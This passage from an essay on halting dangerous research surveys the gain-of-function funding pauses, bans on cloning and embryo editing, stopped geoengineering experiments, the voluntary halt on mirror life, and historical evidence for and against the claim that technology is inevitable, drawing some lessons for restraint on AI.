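The government imposed the next halt after accidents in its own laboratories. Akst reported in *Moratorium on Gain-of-Function Research* that as many as 75 staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) may have come into contact with anthrax in June 2014, and that officials found forgotten vials of smallpox in storage a few weeks later. The CDC had also let H5N1 contaminate a milder flu sample.

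On 17 October 2014 the U.S. government stopped new funding for certain "gain-of-function" research, which gives a pathogen new or stronger abilities (U.S. Government, 2014). The pause applied to projects that might reasonably be expected to make influenza, MERS or SARS viruses cause worse disease in mammals or spread more easily between them through the air. Disease surveillance and computer modelling could continue, and so could any project that an agency head considered urgently necessary for public health or national security. Only the health department had funded the projects in dispute, but the pause bound every federal agency. According to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, this removed any impression that researchers could apply to a different agency instead.

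The pause was only partly mandatory for work already under way. Officials stopped projects they had commissioned under contract, but could only ask scientists with existing grants to pause.

Accounts differ on how many projects the pause affected. In November 2014 the U.S. Government (2014) said that NIH had written to the leaders of 18 projects that might fall under it, and that the number could change. Schmidt (2021), in *Gain-of-function research*, gives a figure of 18 laboratories, probably from that early list. Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research* puts the total number of projects stopped at 21. According to Science Trends' *U.S. Has Lifted A 3-Year Long Ban On Creating Deadly Viruses*, NIH later let ten of these continue, while the other 11, eight on flu and three on MERS, stayed on hold.

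Officials had expected to finish in under a year, with six months for advice and three for writing a policy, but they took 38 months. The funding pause on gain-of-function research ended on 19 December 2017, when the health department issued a framework for reviewing proposals one by one (NIH, *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects*).

People still dispute whether NIH kept to its own pause. Throughout the pause, it helped fund coronavirus research at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. One of the viruses involved was about 90% genetically similar to the SARS virus. NIH's infectious disease institute told reporters that the pause applied to the SARS virus and not to its relatives. Ebright replied that the policy had never made this distinction. Schmidt found no consensus among scientists about who was right, and no evidence that NIH-funded research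 had started the Covid-19 pandemic.

The pause came too late to delay the capability that had caused the alarm, because two laboratories had already shown in 2011 that they could make bird flu spread between mammals. It did delay any findings from the 11 projects. How much that delay mattered depends on whether such experiments help predict or prevent pandemics, which virologists dispute.

#### US policy since 2025

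In May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to suspend federally funded work that might count as "dangerous gain-of-function research" and to write a new policy. The magazine Reason (2025) reported that by September the deadlines had passed with no policy, and that there were signs NIH was still funding risky virus research.

The policy finally came in July 2026. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bars federal funding for research that has a substantial risk of producing any of seven outcomes, if the result could seriously harm society. The outcomes include making a biological agent more harmful or more transmissible, helping it resist treatment, and recreating an extinct one. An independent board will review borderline proposals. Institutions that break the rules can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years. In NIH's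 *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the agency's director called the policy the first explicit prohibition of this research.

The policy has no end date, so it is a halt rather than a pause. It applies only to funding. According to a footnote, Congress would have to pass a law to stop all such research, including privately funded work. Purely computational research remains allowed, even if it includes designing new biological agents, unless it involves a country or institution on a US list of concern.

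The 2014 pause named three kinds of virus, whereas the new policy covers every biological agent. A broader definition was already having an effect in 2025. An NIH spokesperson told the magazine Undark that by late 2024 the agency was funding no studies likely to produce an enhanced pandemic pathogen (*The Elusive Payoff of Gain-of-Function Research*), yet officials suspended 40 projects the following year. About half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable, according to the Chinese news site 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026).

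Those projects remain suspended until agencies issue detailed guidance and set up the review board. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* gave mid-November 2026 as the planned start, although the policy allows some guidance to come as late as January 2027. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch has long wanted stricter controls, but he told Reardon (2026), in *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, that officials could apply the policy in ways ranging from "too permissive to too restrictive". The microbiologists' society ASM (2026) warned that shutting down such broad categories of research would weaken the country's response to outbreaks. Ralph Baric, a leading coronavirus researcher, had told Undark that restrictions could shift virology to countries with looser rules.

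### Human cloning and heritable genome editing

When Scottish scientists announced in February 1997 that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, governments reacted within days. President Clinton barred federal funding for human cloning in March and asked private laboratories to hold off as well. Britain outlawed reproductive cloning, the creation of a cloned child, in 2001, and dozens of other countries have similar laws. The United Nations adopted a non-binding declaration against human cloning in 2005. The United States still has no federal law against reproductive cloning, though several states ban it.

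The halt on human reproductive cloning has lasted almost thirty years. In December 2002 Clonaid, a company linked to a religious movement that believes aliens created humanity, said it had produced a cloned baby, but it never offered proof. Laboratory work on cloning continued, and in 2013 a team in Oregon obtained stem cells from cloned human embryos. In 2018 Chinese scientists reported the first monkeys cloned by the method used to clone Dolly the sheep.

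Laws against cloning children have probably delayed it, but it's hard to say by how much. The Chinese team that cloned monkeys implanted 79 embryos in 21 surrogate mothers to get two healthy babies. Few doctors would want to try that with women, and few parents want a clone, so the laws may have mostly forbidden something that hardly anyone was eager to do.

More people might want heritable genome editing, because it could spare children an inherited disease. In December 2015, three years after biologists introduced the cheap and precise editing method CRISPR, an international summit in Washington declared that it would be irresponsible to make gene-edited babies until the safety problems were solved and society broadly agreed. The summit could not enforce this. That same month, the US Congress used a spending law to stop the drug regulator from considering applications for trials of heritable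 editing, and it has kept renewing the provision.

In November 2018 the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited in an attempt to make them resistant to HIV. A third edited child was born in 2019. He had told several foreign scientists about his plans, and some had advised him against them, but none raised a public alarm. Nearly every expert thought the experiment was wrong, but the norm against edited babies failed because one scientist disagreed, as Bostrom and colleagues' unilateralist's curse would predict.

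The Chinese authorities stopped He Jiankui's work on gene-edited babies. In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison and a fine of three million yuan for practising medicine illegally, and gave two of his collaborators lighter sentences. China has since made it a specific crime to implant an edited or cloned human embryo. The punishment may have deterred others. Denis Rebrikov, a Russian biologist, said in 2019 that he wanted to implant edited embryos too, but held back after his country's health ministry called it premature. By the end of 2025 nobody had announced another birth from an edited embryo.

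He's announcement also prompted calls for a formal moratorium. Lander and colleagues proposed one four months later, and in May 2025 three organisations representing cell and gene therapy researchers and companies asked for one lasting ten years. A 2020 survey by Françoise Baylis and colleagues found that, of 96 countries with relevant policies, 75 already prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo and none expressly allowed it.

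Scientists have meanwhile continued to edit embryos in the laboratory. Britain licensed such research in 2016 on condition that nobody implant the embryos. That condition is a fair example of a line between research and use that people have respected.

Companies are now approaching that line. In 2025 at least three American start-ups, Preventive, Manhattan Genomics and Bootstrap Bio, said they were working on embryo editing. Preventive had raised about $30 million, including money from Brian Armstrong, head of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. Preventive said it would establish whether editing was safe before trying to create a child. According to news reports, some of these companies had considered working in countries with looser laws. This suggests that the American restrictions matter to them, and also how they might get around those restrictions.

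It is unclear whether the halt has delayed safe embryo editing. He Jiankui showed that a determined scientist could produce edited children by 2018, but his editing caused unintended changes and left some cells unedited. The prohibition has probably prevented more such births. The research needed to make embryo editing safe is mostly laboratory work, which has remained legal in several countries, although the United States has not allowed federal funding for it.

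### Outdoor solar geoengineering experiments

Solar geoengineering would cool the Earth by reflecting a little sunlight into space, for instance by spraying fine particles into the stratosphere. Harvard researchers planned the Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment, or SCoPEx, to study how such particles behave. A balloon about 20 kilometres up would have released at most a couple of kilograms of material, such as chalk dust, then flown back through the plume to measure it.

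The team never released anything. In 2021 it planned a flight from northern Sweden to test the balloon and its instruments, with no particles on board. The Saami Council, which represents the region's indigenous people, and Swedish environmental groups objected that nobody had consulted them and that the technology was too dangerous to develop. Harvard's own advisory committee recommended postponing the flight until the team had talked to the public, and the Swedish Space Corporation, which was to launch the balloon, cancelled the flight. In March 2024 Harvard announced that the lead researcher, Frank Keutsch, was no longer pursuing the experiment, which until then had only been postponed.

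SCoPEx's opponents worried that research would make deployment seem normal and give governments an excuse to put off cutting emissions. Nobody thought the experiment's few kilograms of chalk would hurt anyone. The case is a clear counterexample to the claim that people can restrict only the use of a technology, because opponents stopped a piece of research, without a law, long before there was any use to restrict.

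In 2012 the scientists running SPICE, a British project, cancelled a plan to spray water through a one-kilometre hose attached to a balloon, because of a patent dispute and the lack of rules for such experiments. In 2024 the city council of Alameda, California, refused to let University of Washington researchers go on spraying sea salt from the deck of an old aircraft carrier, although the city's consultants had found no measurable risk to health.

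Other people kept working on geoengineering, some of them with computer models, which need no launch site. In 2022 a start-up called Make Sunsets began releasing balloons filled with sulphur dioxide in Mexico and selling "cooling credits" to pay for them. It did this without asking the Mexican government for permission, and the government responded by announcing a ban. In 2025 a British government agency committed about £57 million to research that included small outdoor trials, and Stardust, a company developing its own reflective particles, raised $60 million.

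Opponents stopped a university team whose advisory committee and published plans gave people a chance to object, but not a company that launched its balloons without asking first. If halts work mainly on groups that seek permission, they can leave the field to the least careful ones.

The end of SCoPEx probably made little difference to when anyone could deploy the technology. A government would need a fleet of high-altitude aircraft to do that, and Harvard wasn't building one. But researchers lost a chance to learn about side effects, such as how particles affect the ozone layer. Supporters of the research think this loss makes a future deployment more dangerous, while opponents reply that a world with less research is less likely to deploy at all, and both may be right.

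### Mirror life

Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image versions, like left and right gloves, and life on Earth uses mostly one version of each. A mirror organism would be a microbe built from the opposite versions. Immune systems recognise invaders partly by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to detect a mirror organism. The predators and viruses that limit the numbers of ordinary bacteria might also fail to attack it.

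In December 2024, a group of 38 scientists warned of this danger in *Science* and asked that nobody create mirror organisms unless strong evidence emerged that they would be safe. They also asked funders not to support work with that goal. Some of the scientists had helped start the field. Kate Adamala, of the University of Minnesota, had been trying to build a mirror cell and gave up the project.

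No one can yet make a mirror organism, and "Confronting Risks of Mirror Life" (2024) estimated that the capability was at least ten years away. The paper asked researchers to give up an aim, which is easier than giving up a working technique. It did not ask anyone to stop making mirror molecules, which may be useful as medicines because the body breaks them down slowly.

Chemists continue to work on mirror molecules, and the dispute is about how far they should go. A complete mirror version of the ribosome, the machine cells use to make proteins, would be useful for producing drugs but would also be a large step towards a mirror cell. Ireland (2026) reports in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* that almost everyone agrees creating mirror life would be a bad idea, but that preventing it is proving difficult.

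In 2026 the halt on creating mirror life was still voluntary, with some government support. Cara (2026), in *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?*, reported that scientists were campaigning in June for a ban or at least heavy restrictions. In July the United States included the creation of mirror organisms in its list of research that federal agencies may not fund. In September 虎嗅网 noted that no government had outlawed the research and that scientists disagreed about whether it was time for a ban. *Alerte à la biologie miroir*, in CNRS Le journal, the magazine of France's national research agency, described the field as in its infancy. In November Nield (2026), in *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity*, reported a possible way to detect mirror life, which might one day help people check whether others were respecting a ban.

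It's too early to say whether the halt has delayed anything. If the capability is ten years away, nobody has yet had the chance to break the agreement as He Jiankui broke the norm against creating gene-edited babies.

### What made a halt easier

Research seems to have been easier to halt when few laboratories could do it, it depended on public funds, what had to stop was narrowly defined, and the work had low commercial value.

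| Halt | Who could do the work | Main funding | What had to stop | Commercial value | Did it hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | A small academic field | Public | Two types of experiment | High, but years away | Yes, for seven months |
| H5N1, 2012 | Four or five groups | Public | Making one virus spread better in mammals | Low | Yes, for a year |
| US virus funding, 2014 | About 20 projects | Public | Strengthening three kinds of virus | Low | Mostly, for 38 months |
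| Human cloning, 1997 | A few skilled teams | Mixed | Creating a cloned child | Low | Yes, so far |
| Embryo editing, 2015 | Many laboratories | Mixed | Creating an edited child | Rising | No, one scientist broke it |
| SCoPEx, 2021 | One team | Private donations | One experiment | Low for Harvard | Yes, but others went ahead |
| Mirror life, 2024 | Nobody yet | Mostly public | Creating a mirror organism | Low | Nobody could have broken it yet |

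A moratorium is easier to organise when few laboratories can do the work. With five flu groups, the organisers could get almost everyone to sign. Many fertility clinics and university departments have between them the skills needed for embryo editing, which meant that far more people might go ahead.

A government can stop research without passing a law by withdrawing public funding, but this doesn't stop work funded by others. Fouchier restarted the part of his research that NIH didn't pay for, and the 2001 US rule on stem cell funding had the same limit. SCoPEx had private donors but stopped because the company that ran its launch site backed out. Research seems easier to halt when the researchers depend on somebody who can say no, whether or not that is a government.

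Any definition of the research to be halted will either leave room for dispute over its boundary or cover work that poses little pandemic risk. A narrow definition makes a halt easier to accept, because most of the field can carry on, but NIH and its critics could disagree for years over whether one covered a close relative of the SARS virus. The broad American definition of 2026 leaves less room for such disputes, but officials working to a broad definition have already suspended tuberculosis projects that few people would call a pandemic risk.

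Halts may be shorter when the research has commercial value. Recombinant DNA had the most valuable applications and one of the shortest halts, while reproductive cloning had almost no market and its halt has lasted longest. Embryo editing will be a better test, because investors are now paying people to find out how far the restrictions can be loosened.

Five cases are too few to show how much each condition matters. The conditions tend to occur together, since a small academic field usually has public funding and nothing to sell. Other explanations are also possible. The biologists of 1974 were afraid for their own health, most people find human cloning repugnant, and mirror life is extremely difficult to make.

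These five cases also can't show how often halts succeed, so they are little help in estimating the chances of the next attempt. All five are known because somebody organised a halt and other people noticed it. A fair count would also include attempts that failed early, dangerous research that nobody tried to stop, and secret violations. The cases do refute the claim that nobody can ever stop research, since a single success is enough to refute it.

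### What Asilomar left out

Asilomar is the case people most often cite as a model, but critics have complained ever since that it dealt only with safety. The participants asked whether an altered microbe might escape and make people ill, but left out biological weapons, genetic screening, human gene editing, the effects of modified crops, and the question of who should decide about such things.

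Berg replied that these possibilities were still far off, and that a three-day meeting had to focus on whether the experiments people were already planning were dangerous. The organisers expected others to deal with the remaining issues as they became urgent. His answer was reasonable for gene therapy and modified crops, which took another fifteen years or more to arrive, but poor for weapons, because the Soviet Union was already setting up a secret programme to apply the new genetics to germ warfare.

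Berg also believed that the scientists had earned the public's trust by raising the alarm themselves and letting journalists watch. More than a tenth of the participants came from the news media. But reporters could only describe the decision, and nobody there represented the people who lived near the laboratories. Critics objected to what Berg wrote openly, that the participants wanted the science to move forward and did not want to leave the rules "to be set by others".

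Berg doubted that the model would work for later disputes, such as those over embryo research and genetically modified crops. In 1975 the scientists acted before opposing camps had formed. The later disputes involve commercial interests and moral disagreements that no panel of experts can settle, and he thought compromise might be possible only through politics.

Recombinant DNA research eventually became a political issue. In the summer of 1976, weeks after NIH issued its guidelines, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, asked Harvard and MIT to hold off on the riskier experiments while a board of local residents, none of them specialists, studied the question. Many biologists expected a bad outcome, but after several months of hearings the board recommended that the work go ahead with slightly stricter safeguards than NIH required, and the council agreed.

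## The record of abandoned technologies and the claim of inevitability

Biologists have paused experiments, and protesters have kept a geoengineering balloon on the ground. Someone who thinks technology is unstoppable can accept this and still argue that somebody will eventually build whatever people can build. This claim is about technology in general, so five case histories can't settle it. It also comes in several versions, and different evidence would count against each.

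### Two versions of the claim

The French sociologist Jacques Ellul made the pessimistic version of the inevitability claim famous in *La Technique*, published in French in 1954 and in English in 1964 as *The Technological Society* (Matlack 2015). By "technique" Ellul meant any method for reaching a given end, including bookkeeping as well as machines. He believed techniques in modern societies build on one another and multiply without anyone directing them. Robert Watson-Watt, a pioneer of radar, attributed this pessimism to Ellul's having been "brought up mainly on a diet of printed paper".

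But some people who worked on new technologies agreed with Ellul. The political theorist Langdon Winner collected their testimony in *Autonomous Technology* (1977). When German physicists in Allied captivity heard about Hiroshima in 1945, Werner Heisenberg told them that if Otto Hahn hadn't discovered uranium fission, someone else might have done so a few years later. The mathematician Norbert Wiener wrote in 1947 that suppressing his new science of cybernetics would only leave it to "the most irresponsible and most venal of our engineers". Robert Oppenheimer recalled that people could still argue against the hydrogen bomb in 1949, when the plans made little technical sense, but that by 1951 it was "technically so sweet that you could not argue about that". This testimony is weaker evidence that the scientists were right than of what they felt, since a physicist who thinks the bomb was unavoidable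 has less reason to blame himself.

People often call Ellul's view technological determinism, but that term usually refers to a claim about technology's effects on society. Winner divides the strong form into two hypotheses: that a society's technology is the fundamental condition affecting everything else about it, and that changes in technology are the most important source of social change. Both could be true of a society that was able to refuse a new machine. The standard objection is that nobody can isolate technology as the cause, because societies also shape their tools. Japanese and Italian engineers, for example, build different machines for the same job. This objection also bears on Ellul's view, since machines that vary with local tradition aren't developing purely by a logic of their own.

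Evidence against Ellul would be a modern society that deliberately went without a workable and useful technique for a long time. An ancient example, such as the small steam engine that Hero of Alexandria built and his contemporaries treated as a toy, doesn't count because Ellul was writing about societies that rush to apply whatever they invent. But his defenders can treat any decision to stop as a temporary detour. Winner suspected that Ellul had assumed from the start that individual choices hardly matter, and later claimed to have discovered it. Winner's own, milder conclusion was that outcomes aren't inevitable in any absolute sense, but that people seldom get a real chance to choose them.

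In *The Future of Humanity*, Nick Bostrom (2009) gave a more precise version of the claim, which he called the technological completion conjecture. According to the conjecture, people will sooner or later obtain every important basic capability that any possible technology could give them, provided that scientific and technological development doesn't effectively cease. He reasoned that neglecting one line of research closes only the direct route to a capability. People may still reach it indirectly, or general progress in instruments and understanding may make the direct route so easy that a tiny effort is enough. Reading a human genome, for example, first took an international project more than a decade, but a single laboratory can now do it in days.

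Bostrom names two ways the conjecture could be false. Some capability might be physically possible but too difficult to reach however long people tried. Or people might never develop the only technology that would provide some capability, even though they could have and other research continued. A permanent ban on one field would be an example of the second. A worldwide collapse of science would not refute the conjecture, because it applies only if research continues.

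The conjecture also has no deadline, so it is an objection to relinquishment but is compatible with a pause, even one of 300 years. Bostrom adds that people who obtain a capability may never use it.

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, has made a similar argument from history. *Efficacy of AI Activism* (Harrison, 2023) summarises his argument that the Ottoman Empire did without a printing press until 1727 and Japan's rulers shut out the world for almost 300 years, yet both societies had to give in. Suleyman concludes that for technologies with very many uses "proliferation is the default". Harrison replies that a delay of centuries, or even a much shorter one, may be enough for someone worried about a dangerous technology.

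### Discoveries that several people made

The best evidence for inevitability is that people keep making the same discovery independently. Alexander Graham Bell filed his telephone patent only hours before Elisha Gray reached the patent office, according to Brian Potter's account, which (Roughly) Daily (2025) reprinted. Ogburn and Thomas (1922), in *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, listed 148 such coincidences from 1420 to 1901 and concluded that an invention doesn't depend on any single inventor once its preconditions are in place. In a passage that Kelly (2010) quotes, they name six men who each claimed to have applied electricity to the railway, and ask whether the electric railway wasn't inevitable once people had railways and electric motors.

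According to Brooke, the sociologist Robert Merton held that multiple discovery is the rule, and that when only one person is credited with a discovery, it is usually because the others heard about it before they finished. But Merton (1963) also qualified this idea in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*. Historians rarely know how many people besides the discoverer were working on a problem, and he warned that if funders reduce that number, the discovery "may become anything but inevitable", at least for some time.

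The formula for laboratories that decide independently, extended over several years, shows why this matters for a halt. If each of $n$ teams has a chance $p$ of succeeding in any year, the chance that at least one succeeds within $T$ years is

$$1-(1-p)^{nT}.$$

If 20 teams each have a 10% chance of success per year, the chance that at least one succeeds within five years is more than 99.99%. It is still more than 99.99% if one team gives up, which is Heisenberg's point about Hahn. It falls to zero if all 20 stop, and to 41% if 19 stop and one carries on in secret at the same speed. Multiple discovery is evidence that a field can easily do without any one discoverer, but not evidence of what happens when everyone stops for the same reason, because Bell, Gray and the rest were all free to continue.

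Lists of famous independent discoveries don't show how common such discoveries are. Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, gathered studies that tried to estimate the rate. In structural biology, where researchers deposit their results in a shared database before publication, two or more teams had independently worked on about 2.9% of the proteins. A 1966 survey of scientists implies a similar rate, about 2.5% per project. The rate for American patents was around 0.02%. If the chance that somebody else publishes an idea stays at 2% to 3% a year, the chance that nobody does so within twenty years is 54% to 67%.

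There is also evidence from scientists who couldn't read one another's work. After the First World War cut German science off from Allied science, the topics of papers on the two sides drifted apart. During the Cold War, the American mathematician Persi Diaconis was stuck on a problem for 20 years before finding that Soviet mathematicians had done a lot of work on similar problems.

Ordinary ideas are therefore much less inevitable than Ogburn and Thomas supposed, but ideas whose importance people can see in advance are an exception. The most popular group of proteins in the database attracted almost 50 times as many submissions as the typical group. If the yearly chance of rediscovery is 10% instead of 2% or 3%, the chance that an idea stays undiscovered for twenty years falls to 12%. Clancy offers the 10% only as an illustration and assumes that the yearly chance stays constant, which it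 may not. Still, many people are likely to pursue a technology powerful enough to be feared, so one laboratory's withdrawal will usually cause little delay.

### Two collections of exceptions

Matthijs Maas has been compiling cases in which people delayed, abandoned or never built a technology. He described the list as having about 160 candidates, many of which "need much further analysis", and he used his own judgement to rate how strong the restraint was in each. A case can qualify whether people held back out of fear, thrift, political infighting or simple oversight, so the list includes the flying shuttle.

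Maas gives some striking examples of abandoned technologies in Verfassungsblog. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up radiological weapons, which would have spread radioactive "death dust". A Soviet committee stopped OGAS, an early version of the internet. Edward Teller planned a bomb about 670,000 times as powerful as the one that destroyed Hiroshima, but it was never built. States also abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they started or considered. Nine states have nuclear weapons today, so at least 22 of those programmes didn't lead to an arsenal that still exists. But some of the programmes were only considered, and a government that discussed a bomb for a few months gave up much less than one that had built the reactors.

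AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* uses a much stricter test. It looks for cases in which someone could have expected to gain substantially from a technology but held back because it would harm others. The test excludes a company that drops a product because it doesn't sell, and a government that drops a weapon because it would endanger its own soldiers. It comes closer to the question that matters for a halt, which is whether concern for other people can outweigh a large reward.

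Only three cases on the list had been investigated when the group last updated it in October 2023. The estimates in AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* are very rough:

| Technology | Who held back | Estimated value forgone |
|---|---|---|
| Solar geoengineering | Large countries and global organisations | $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century |
| Nuclear power | Some countries | $1 billion to $10 billion and 1,000 to 10,000 lives a year |
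| Trials that deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine | Drug companies and ethics boards | $1 trillion to $10 trillion and 100,000 to a million lives during Covid-19 |

These sums are what the world might have gained, but the test depends on what the people who held back would have gained. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* acknowledges this difference as the biggest reason to doubt its own cases. Infecting volunteers might have brought Covid vaccines forward by more than a month, but it isn't clear that Pfizer would have earned more from selling them earlier. The ethics boards that stood in the way had even less to gain. People blame a regulator for approving something that goes wrong and give it little credit for approving something that goes well, so caution served the boards' own interests.

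The nuclear case holds up better, because cheaper power would have saved some utilities and governments a lot of money. It also bears on the view that governments can restrict only the use of a technology. New technologies usually get cheaper as people build more of them. If $C_1$ is the cost per unit at the start and $Q$ is the total built so far, relative to the starting amount, the cost is roughly

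$$C(Q)=C_1Q^{-b},$$

where a larger $b$ means faster learning. Suppose that each doubling of the total cuts the cost by 20%. After one doubling the cost is 80% of what it was, and after three it is 51%. From about 1970, regulation and public opposition reduced the number of reactors that anyone built. Engineers therefore had fewer chances to learn how to build them cheaply and safely, and the resulting high prices discouraged further orders. Nobody had forbidden reactor research, but restricting the use of reactors slowed their development all the same.

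### Sweden gives up the bomb

Sweden worked on nuclear weapons from the 1940s to the 1960s and, in Harrison's account, had the capability to build them by the late 1950s. It also had a motive, as a neutral country near the Soviet Union with no ally bound by treaty to defend it. At first most Swedes and many leading members of the governing Social Democratic party were in favour. By 1968 Sweden had formally abandoned the programme.

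Harrison gives several reasons why Sweden abandoned its pursuit of nuclear weapons. A small arsenal seemed unlikely to deter the Soviet Union and might have drawn Sweden into a war. It would also have competed for money with the welfare state. Public opinion had turned against the weapons, partly because of campaigners such as the Action Group against Swedish Nuclear Bombs, and going ahead would have split the Social Democrats. Harrison estimates that the protests raised the chance of abandonment by 1 to 15 percentage points, but this is an informed guess, since he spent only a few hours on each case.

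The Swedish decision refutes the idea that any state able to build the bomb will build it. South Africa later went further and dismantled six finished bombs. However, Sweden probably wouldn't pass AI Impacts' test, because its leaders decided against the bomb mainly for Sweden's sake. The case also doesn't count against Bostrom's conjecture, because other countries already had nuclear weapons and Sweden kept much of the capability after it stopped its weapons work. It kept its physicists and went on to build a large nuclear power industry.

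This is true of nearly all the abandoned nuclear programmes. They are good evidence that states can limit the spread of an existing technology, but they provide much less evidence about whether the world could have prevented the first bomb.

### The Soviet Union keeps its germ weapons

Under the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, states promised never to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons. The United States had already renounced them in 1969. The convention let states continue research for protective and peaceful purposes, and it did not provide for inspectors to check what they were doing.

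The Soviet Union signed the convention and then expanded its programme. It placed much of the work in Biopreparat, an organisation that officially developed civilian medicines and vaccines. By the 1980s the programme employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 64 people. The authorities blamed contaminated meat. Western governments had suspicions but little proof until 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of the institutes, defected to Britain and described the programme. President Boris Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992.

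AI Impacts cites Soviet germ warfare research as the best example of a government secretly doing what most people consider unethical. It is also a real case of the secret team in the calculation above. The Soviets didn't stop when the Americans did, so for about twenty years the ban restrained only the United States. The Soviets could hide the work fairly easily because a factory that grows bacteria for vaccines looks much like one that grows them for weapons.

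Sweden and the Soviet Union expected different results from a halt. Swedish leaders had come to think the bomb would make Sweden less safe, so nobody had to monitor them. Soviet leaders still wanted the weapons and faced no inspectors. Models of racing describe this as the difference between a trust dilemma and a prisoner's dilemma. Other countries can't tell from a treaty signature which of the two a country believes it is in.

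### How far to trust the lists

Secret violations make restraint look more common than it is. A historian listing successful bans in 1978 would probably have included the Biological Weapons Convention, because its violations were still secret. Maas stresses that restraint can also look rarer than it is, since his list can include only publicly documented cases and a project that a ministry quietly dropped may have gone unrecorded. Winner found little evidence that any scientist had ever suppressed a discovery for fear of its effects, but a scientist who succeeded in doing so would have left little trace of it.

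Many of the listed technologies may also have been bad ideas. American engineers spent about fifteen years and a billion dollars on a nuclear-powered aircraft before President Kennedy cancelled it in 1961. Shielding the crew made it very heavy, a crash would have scattered radioactive material, and missiles could by then reach the same targets. Maas mentions both risk and expense as reasons for the cancellation. But if the aircraft would never have been worth flying, giving it up took little restraint.

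The compilers sometimes disagree about a case. AI Impacts lists the use of nuclear explosions in construction as a temptation that people may have resisted, though it hasn't investigated the case. Harrison attributes the end of Project Ploughshare, the American programme to develop such uses, mainly to rising costs, poor commercial prospects and a fading geopolitical rationale.

Early electric cars are harder to classify. Maas writes that they once had an equal share of the American market and declined because people came to see petrol cars as more masculine and wanted to go touring. The rival explanation is the battery, which made electric cars heavy and limited their range. Much of the countryside also had no electricity to charge them, while Ford made petrol cars cheap and the electric starter removed the need to crank them by hand. The two explanations overlap, because the wish to go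 touring counted against electric cars only if they couldn't go far. On either account, electric cars declined because buyers chose something else, not because anyone decided to halt them. The case therefore shows that a workable technology can be neglected for decades, but not that anyone can bring this about on purpose.

Japan's restrictions on guns are weaker evidence of an abandoned technology than the popular story of a ban suggests. Maas lists a 250-year ban on firearms under the Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled from 1603 to 1868. Noel Perrin popularized this account in *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), but later historians have disputed it. The shoguns controlled gunmaking and restricted ownership but did not abolish guns. Lords kept them in their arsenals, and farmers used them to drive animals off their crops. Japan was also at peace for most of the period, which may be enough to explain why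 hardly anyone improved guns.

Sorting some of the cases by the same questions shows how few of them are clear examples of restraint:

| Case | Did it work? | Would it have benefited whoever held back? | Did anyone decide to stop? | Did others go ahead? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swedish nuclear weapons | Probably would have | Doubtful | Yes | Yes |
| Nuclear-powered aircraft | Never flew on nuclear power | Probably not | Yes | No |
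| Early electric cars | Yes, over short distances | Less and less | No | Yes, decades later |
| Guns in Tokugawa Japan | Yes | Little, in peacetime | Only in part | Yes |
| Nuclear power in Italy | Yes | Probably | Yes | Yes |
| Infecting volunteers to test Covid vaccines | Probably would have | Unclear | Yes | Yes, but late |

None of these is a working technology that the whole world gave up even though it would clearly have made money for its developers. The closest may be CFCs, ozone-damaging chemicals once used in refrigerators and spray cans. Countries agreed in 1987 to cut them and later phased them out almost entirely. But Harrison notes that the manufacturer DuPont had realised it could profit from selling substitutes.

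Suleyman's claim that proliferation is the default fits this record fairly well for the whole world over the long run, but not as a claim about what a particular country must do within a generation. Italy has gone without nuclear power for decades while importing electricity from neighbours that use it.

### What past restraint had that AI lacks

Maas thinks the record should make people less pessimistic about restraint in general, but he doesn't expect AI to be an easy case. Many of the abandoned technologies had no paying customers, whereas AI developers can sell each model while they work on the next. AI Impacts adds that AI developers can probably keep more of the value they create than builders of nuclear plants could.

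A single institution also often controlled the whole line of work on an abandoned technology. When the American government lost interest in nuclear-powered aircraft, no other American developer could easily take over. By contrast, several companies are developing frontier AI, and if one of them stops, its staff can move to another. Maas also thinks AI has few of the features that have helped countries agree to ban weapons.

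The last feature on his list is public aversion, which he judged weak or absent for AI in 2022. That may have changed, since most Americans in the poll that Roussel and colleagues cite wanted to hold back superintelligence for now. Public aversion helped end Sweden's nuclear programme, but Swedish voters had to persuade only their own government.

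## Statistical studies and interviews on restricted research

When a restriction applies to one field or country but not to another, researchers can sometimes estimate what would have happened without it, which lists of abandoned technologies and case histories can't show. They have done this mostly for limits on funding, which start on known dates and affect identifiable groups. The results are therefore better evidence about withdrawing money than about outright bans.

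### Estimating what would have happened

Economists call the usual method difference-in-differences. They look for a field that resembles the restricted one but faced no restriction, and assume that the two would otherwise have grown at the same rate. If $R_0$ and $R_1$ are the restricted field's output before and after the restriction, and $C_0$ and $C_1$ are the comparison field's output, the estimated effect is

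$$\frac{R_1/R_0}{C_1/C_0}-1.$$

Suppose the restricted field grows from 100 papers a year to 120, while the comparison field grows from 100 to 200. The restricted field has grown, but it publishes 40% fewer papers than it would have at the comparison field's pace.

The results depend heavily on the choice of comparison field. If that field would have grown faster anyway, the method wrongly attributes the difference to the restriction. If scientists leave the restricted field to work in the comparison field, the method exaggerates the damage, because their papers are lost from one field's count and added to the other's.

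### The American stem cell rule of 2001

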